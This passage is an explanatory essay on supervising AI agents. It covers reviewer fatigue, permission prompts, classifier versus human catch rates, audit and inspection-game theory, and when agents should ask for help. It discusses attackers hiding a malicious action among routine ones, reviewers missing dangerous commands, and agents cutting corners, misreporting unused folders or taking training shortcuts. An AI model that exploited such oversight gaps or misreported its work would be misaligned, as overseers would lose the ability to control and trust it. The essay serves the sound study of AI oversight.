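In this model, extra cases cause harm only when they come before dangerous ones. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 could see the 83 dangerous actions first, the formula implies that reviewing all 125 actions would let through about 37% of the dangerous ones, better than the 42% in the table. No program can sort actions that well, but even a rough ranking would help, as long as the agents can wait for the reviewer's answers.

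Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, but real dangers are usually rare, so here is the same curve applied to a more realistic case. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests in a day, and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who looks at all 500 will miss it 73% of the time. If a filter with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate screens the requests first, the reviewer sees only about 26 and hasn't yet tired. The chance of missing the dangerous request falls to about 10%, nearly all of which is the chance that the filter fails to flag it.

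An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when a program escalated 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after only 50 routine actions. When a program escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh for about the first hundred routine actions.

### What reviewers actually catch

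Real reviewers may do badly long before they are tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

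Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered more than 50 requests. Fatigue could explain the difference, although the people who reached 50 requests may have differed in other ways. But unlike Turan's reviewer, who starts out perfect, these testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. If all of them had done as well as those tested early, the overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

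The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own project, and Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. But the gap is too large for either fact to easily explain it.

The results also show that two reviewers' mistakes can be far from independent. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. People would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16, if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught 6. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

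In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or design rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay attention when they are asked one large question instead of dozens of small ones.

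Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. A company that adds more requests may therefore get less review.

Specialists also dismiss correct warnings. At Anthropic, automated monitors look for training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and a person judges each flagged task. By spring 2026, faulty tasks were appearing faster than the company could fix or remove them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Such a habit can easily form when few flags are correct. If only one in 1,100 is correct, a reviewer who dismisses every flag unread is right more than 99.9% of the time.

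### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to find out how they oversee agents at work, and reported the results in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

They did much of their supervision before the agent did anything. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, worked out a plan with it, and split large jobs into small ones that were easy to test. They rarely watched the agent work, and did most of their checking at the end, when they reviewed the finished code.

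That review was hard because they hadn't written the code and there was a lot of it. When they asked the agent to fix one thing, it might change others, so they felt they had to read everything again. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly what the code did. Others used four kinds of shortcut:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
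- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used a language or tool they didn't know.

Each shortcut saves review time but misses different errors. A plan to tidy up a database may look fine even if the agent later deletes the wrong table. Tests are a weaker check when the agent also wrote them, because the code and the tests can share the same misunderstanding of the request. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed, but this helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

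A developer who doesn't know the language an agent is using would probably miss most errors, so a long review might not be worth the time. But trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory leaves nobody checking the work, so it would make more sense to pass the code to someone who knows the language.

Dhanorkar and colleagues don't measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. Their sample is small, and the developers mostly gave agents short jobs, so it was reasonable not to watch them. By late 2026 agents could work alone for many hours, and a review at the end comes too late to prevent any irreversible actions they take along the way.

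### Load limits, planted cases and ways to undo

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends several remedies for overloaded reviewers. There is little evidence of how well these work, and most of it comes from other sources.

One remedy is for the company to limit how many cases each reviewer handles in a given period. It tracks how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent. When the load is too high, it slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. In Turan's simulation, doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 roughly halved the danger let through at the best setting. Anthropic's experiment suggests a much smaller benefit for permission requests, because even the fresh testers caught so little. A limit would probably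 help more if reviewers used the extra time to examine each case more closely, not just to rest.

Anthropic used a drastic version of this remedy when it couldn't keep up with faulty tasks in its training. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks and brought them back only after fixing them. A company can do this with its own training tasks more easily than with agents that customers depend on.

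Another remedy is to test reviewers with planted problems, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. That experiment revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in the 97% approval rate. A handful of planted cases isn't enough, because if a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

People also have to agree that a planted case is dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label his 125 actions as each one. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A company can avoid such disputes by planting only clear-cut problems, but then it won't learn how reviewers handle subtle ones.

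Planted cases can test the filters as well as the people. A company can hide a few invented break-ins throughout its stored transcripts before searching them. If the search misses all the planted cases in one part of the archive, it may not have covered that part. This test might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's first search if someone had planted a case among the runs it missed.

Reid and colleagues also recommend that software handle low-risk, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on the rest. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review and undo the changes later. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in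 a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

This sorting works only if the unchecked groups contain nothing dangerous. Many users had written rules that let the agent run any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Auto mode ignores these rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

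A company can also make more actions reversible. Suppose the server agent moves unwanted folders to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them right away. A reviewer who gets to a folder on day 20 can still restore it, and a team whose program stops working can get its folder back even if no reviewer noticed the problem. The company has to wait a month for the disk space, and actions that can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger, still need a check before they happen.

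## What changes when the agent can respond to the review?

If an agent behaves differently in cases nobody reviews, the chance of harm depends partly on which cases the overseer plans to review. Ranking cases by the harm a review would prevent leaves this out, because it treats the chance of harm as fixed. Economists study this problem as the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

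Suppose an agent can cut a corner, for example by deleting a folder without making the required backup. Cutting the corner gains it b. If the overseer checks, the agent loses that gain and pays a penalty F. If the overseer checks each case with probability q, cutting the corner is worth, on average,

(1 − q)b − qF.

The agent has nothing to gain from cutting the corner when

q ≥ b/(b + F).

If b is 1 and F is 9, checking one case in ten is enough. That one check protects the other nine cases too, a benefit the ranking leaves out.

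The threshold assumes that a check always finds the violation. If it finds only half of them, the overseer has to check 20% of cases. The paid testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands would have to check about 74%. Reviewers get several chances to find a lasting fault, such as an access rule that is too loose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the chance of finding one at 1 − (1 − dm/n)<sup>c</sup> after c rounds of inspection, where each round covers m of n items and a check catches the fault with probability d. If each round covers a tenth of the items and d is 0.5, the chance is 5% after one round and 51% after 14. The overseer gets only one chance to catch a deletion, because it happens only once.

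### Why neither side can be predictable

The overseer also has to decide whether to check a case. Suppose a check costs k = $5 and catching a violation saves L = $500. If a share v of cases contain violations, a check is worth vL − k on average, so checking is worthwhile only when v is above k/L, or 1%.

If the overseer and the agent both follow predictable plans, at least one of them will have a reason to change. If the agent never cuts corners, every check wastes $5, so the overseer should stop checking. The agent should then always cut corners, which gives the overseer a reason to check every case, and so the agent should stop. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side could improve on alone), in which both sides choose at random. With these numbers, the overseer checks 10% of cases and the agent cuts corners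 in 1%.

The overseer's rate of checking depends on the agent's stakes, and the agent's rate of violation depends on the overseer's. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99, the overseer needs to check only 1% of cases, but violations stay at 1% because k and L haven't changed. Violations fall only if checks take less time or work better, or if catching a violation prevents more loss.

In equilibrium, each case costs the overseer $5 on average, as much as if it checked every case. A check costs $5, and skipping one carries a 1% chance of losing $500. But if the overseer can commit in advance to checking slightly more than 10% of cases, the agent does best by never cutting a corner, and the overseer's cost falls to about 50 cents per case.

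*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds a similar advantage for an inspector with a limited number of visits. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. An overseer who has used up the day's checks by noon cannot deter violations in the afternoon, so some chance of a check should remain until the end of the day.

Keeping the commitment is difficult because successful checks find almost nothing. A manager who judges reviewers by the violations they find will want to cut the program just when it is working. It helps if software picks the cases at random and reviewers can't skip the ones that look dull.

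### Larger penalties or fewer audits

Since the threshold depends on both q and F, an overseer could check rarely and punish heavily. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker worked out when this makes sense for the law. He assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about the average penalty, society saves most by convicting very few offenders and punishing them extremely heavily.

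Becker also gave reasons not to go that far. Prison costs other people money, and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe. Offenders who like risk respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment, and studies of seven American felonies usually found that pattern. *Audit Games* (2013) assumes that setting a high penalty also harms the overseer, for example by creating a climate of fear.

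Heavy penalties also fall on agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the harmless cases they check. With a penalty of 99, an honest agent loses about 5 on average each time a reviewer checks its work, which is five times what it could gain by cutting the corner. It would have good reason to avoid that kind of work.

An overseer can also save checks by letting the agent's own report determine when to look. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two people who share a risk when only one of them can see how things turned out. The other must trust that person's report or pay for an audit. If the auditing rule is fixed, the best contract has the second person audit every report of a bad result and accept every report of a good one. Insurance with a deductible works this way, since the insurer investigates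 claims but doesn't check on customers who file none.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. Suppose a business owner earns $100 in a good year and owes an investor $60 of it, but owes only $20 after a bad year. An owner who falsely reports a bad year keeps $80 instead of $40. If the owner loses everything when an audit exposes the lie, auditing half of the bad-year reports makes lying worth $40 on average, the same as telling the truth. Auditing all of them would cost twice as much and deter no more lies. Even fewer audits would deter an owner who dislikes risk.

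The server agent has a similar incentive to misreport. It can delete a folder and finish the job only if it reports that nobody uses the folder. An overseer who wants honest reports should therefore check a random sample of the folders the agent reports as unused.

### What random checks cost

Suppose that each day agents produce 1,000 risky cases and 1,000 ordinary ones, and reviewers have time to review 200. Reviewing a risky case prevents $100 of harm on average. Honest mistakes affect 0.5% of ordinary cases and do $1,000 of harm each, so reviewing an ordinary case prevents $5 on average. Ranking cases by the harm a review prevents assigns all 200 reviews to risky cases and none to ordinary ones.

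If the overseer never checks ordinary cases, any gain makes it worthwhile for the agent to cut corners on them. The overseer also gets no data to correct the 0.5% estimate. The table shows what happens if the overseer reserves some reviews for randomly chosen ordinary cases.

| Share of reviews reserved | Chance of a check on an ordinary case | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 1 | Harm no longer prevented in risky cases | Pays if the harmful share without checks would exceed |
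|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 49 | $2,000 | 0.69% |
| 25% | 5% | 19 | $5,000 | 0.98% |
| 50% | 10% | 9 | $10,000 | 1.45% |

The last column assumes a penalty large enough for its row, so that only honest mistakes remain. If corner-cutting would otherwise raise the harmful share of ordinary cases to 5%, those cases would do $50,000 of harm a day. Reserving 10% of the reviews would reduce this to $4,900 but add $2,000 of harm in the risky cases.

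If the penalty is only 9, a 2% chance of a check deters nobody, because cutting the corner is still worth 0.8 on average. The checks would still let the overseer soon notice a rise in the harmful share and respond by checking more often. Twenty checks a day would find about one problem every two working weeks when the harmful share is 0.5%, and about ten when it is 5%.

Checking one kind of case more often can also push violations into another. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) compares audit probabilities to road tolls, where changing the toll on one route changes the traffic on all of them. To deter violations everywhere, the overseer has to check more often in the kinds of case where the agent gains more from a violation. With a penalty of 9, the overseer has to check 25% of cases if the gain is 3, and about 1% if the gain is 0.1. These rates don't depend on how much harm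 a violation does, but the overseer still needs to know the harm to decide which kinds of violation are worth deterring.

Reviewers also differ in what they can check. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine some targets. If no reviewer can judge a certain kind of work, random checks won't deter an agent from misbehaving on it.

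### What is a penalty to a model?

A fine deters people because they want to keep their money, but a deployed model with fixed weights loses nothing when a reviewer catches it. The model can respond to review only through what it reads, such as an instruction saying that some of its work will be checked, or through later training based on the reviewer's verdict.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a model as having an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behavior more likely, regardless of what the model wants. If training gives a reward of b for an undetected shortcut and −F for a detected one, the average reward is again (1 − q)b − qF. If the honest alternative earns zero, the shortcut becomes more common when the detection probability q is below b/(b + F) and rarer when it is above, even if the model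 doesn't know that anyone is checking.

Rare, heavy penalties teach a model poorly, though. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts during training. If reviewers check 1% of its work, they have a 37% chance of catching none of the shortcuts, in which case training only rewards them. If they check 10%, the chance of catching none is about 3 in 100,000. A penalty of 99 at the 1% rate and 9 at the 10% rate would give the same average reward, but the model learns from the rewards it actually gets.

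The reviewers' choice of cases also affects what the model can learn. If they choose deletions at random, the model can't tell which ones they will check, so the lesson applies to all deletions. If they check every deletion but no reports, a model that is careful only with deletions scores at least as well as one that is careful with both, and better if shortcuts in reports save effort. Carefulness might still spread from deletions to reports, because models often generalize from one task to another, but we can't tell from the theory how often that happens. The effect can be narrow. After Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, unmentioned shortcuts became more common.

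Agarwal and colleagues also tried training both sides of the game. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the solver, wrote a program or declined to. Another copy, the auditor, could write a test meant to expose a bug. In theory, two sides that learn gradually may not settle at the equilibrium, because each keeps adjusting to the other. So the researchers added a controller that switched among eight sets of rewards during training, favoring those that had recently led to good results.

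The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29% with the controller, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards or when the solver was trained alone. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with the controller gave wrong programs for 57%, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward. But it declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall.

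This is modest evidence for the inspection game. Agarwal and colleagues did one training run per method, and a wrong program usually reflects a lack of skill, which no penalty can deter. The solver seems to have learned when to decline. The experiment also didn't compare kinds of work the auditor examined with kinds it ignored, so it can't show whether selective review changes behavior only in the kinds it examines.

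### Losing control without giving it up

An overseer with too many cases may stop making decisions without ever having delegated them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss can overrule a subordinate's proposal but must first spend time studying the options. A boss who hasn't studied them does best to approve the proposal, because an alternative chosen blindly would probably be worse.

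Suppose the boss's preferred project is worth $100 to the company and the subordinate's is worth $60 on average. The subordinate has a proposal ready 90% of the time. If the boss can study 80% of decisions, the average result is worth about $91, and the subordinate effectively decides 18% of the time. If the boss takes on so much other work that they can study only 10% of decisions, the average falls to about $59 and the subordinate effectively decides 81% of the time, even though the boss's formal powers are the same.

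Urgency has a similar effect. When a decision will soon lose its value, the boss investigates less and approves more. An agent that works quickly and waits for approval at every step creates both kinds of pressure.

Overload also has an advantage in this model. A subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good projects, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organization always has a somewhat overloaded boss. They contrast this with auditing, where everyone knows in advance what counts as a violation and more checking always improves behavior. The advantage may not extend to AI agents. A language model has no obvious reason to search less thoroughly for a good plan because a person might reject it, unless its training created that habit. An overloaded overseer loses control whether or not the agent works harder, so a company shouldn't count on extra initiative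 to make up for that loss.

### When should an agent ask?

An agent can stop and ask the overseer a question instead of waiting for a review. It should do so when the answer is worth more than what the overseer could achieve by spending the same minutes on other cases. *Value of Information* (2026) describes the two risks as acting on too little information and interrupting too often.

Suppose an agent comes across 100 questions in a day, and the answers are worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. Each question takes two minutes of the overseer's time, which are worth $40.

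| Amount the agent counts against each question | Questions it asks | Total value, minus the overseer's time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $1,050 |
| $40 | 60 | $1,830 |
| $90 | 10 | $555 |

An agent asks too often if it ignores how much of the overseer's time it uses, and too rarely if training penalizes interruptions too heavily. Asking too rarely is the worse mistake in this example.

Sometimes the agent can act first and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this option when calculating the value of asking. If there is a 20% chance that the user wants a different format and changing it later would cost $5, asking first is worth $1. If the 20% chance is instead that the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, with a permanent loss of $1,000, asking is worth $200.

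The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person they can ask. Each agent is missing a piece of information, and it can search the records for it, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the next search has only an 8% chance, because the answer probably isn't in the records, and asking becomes more attractive.

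Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, since the answer may arrive before the agent needs it. But it also makes it harder for the person answering to decide whose question comes first. Suppose each answer takes a minute. Agent A has two more minutes of other work, and each minute until it finishes costs $5. Agent B has nothing else to do, and each minute until it finishes costs $1. The person should answer B first, because A will still get its answer by the time its other work is done. If a third agent just like A is also waiting, the person should answer both $5 agents before B, which costs $23 in total, compared with $26 if B goes first. The right order for A and B therefore depends on who else is waiting, so no score calculated for each agent separately can always give the right order. Wang and colleagues prove this in general for their model.

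Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by needing the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and it was 18% to 31% lower than the cost of three standard rules for when to ask. The method assumes that a central program makes all the decisions and is given the chance that each search will succeed, and that the person always answers correctly.

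The method also assumes that the agents want what the person wants. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from informing the boss only if the share of its best result that it expects from the boss's choice is larger than its chance of finding its preferred project itself. A subordinate that expects 30% of its best result from the boss's choice and has a 90% chance of finding its preferred project will say nothing, even if asking takes no time.

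The overseer's random checks should therefore include cases where the agent didn't ask. If the agent saves 2 units by not asking, but loses that saving and another 18 when a reviewer finds that it should have asked, checking 10% of those cases is enough to remove the advantage. The reviewer has to judge the decision not to ask by what the agent knew at the time, because a penalty for every bad result would teach the agent to ask about everything.
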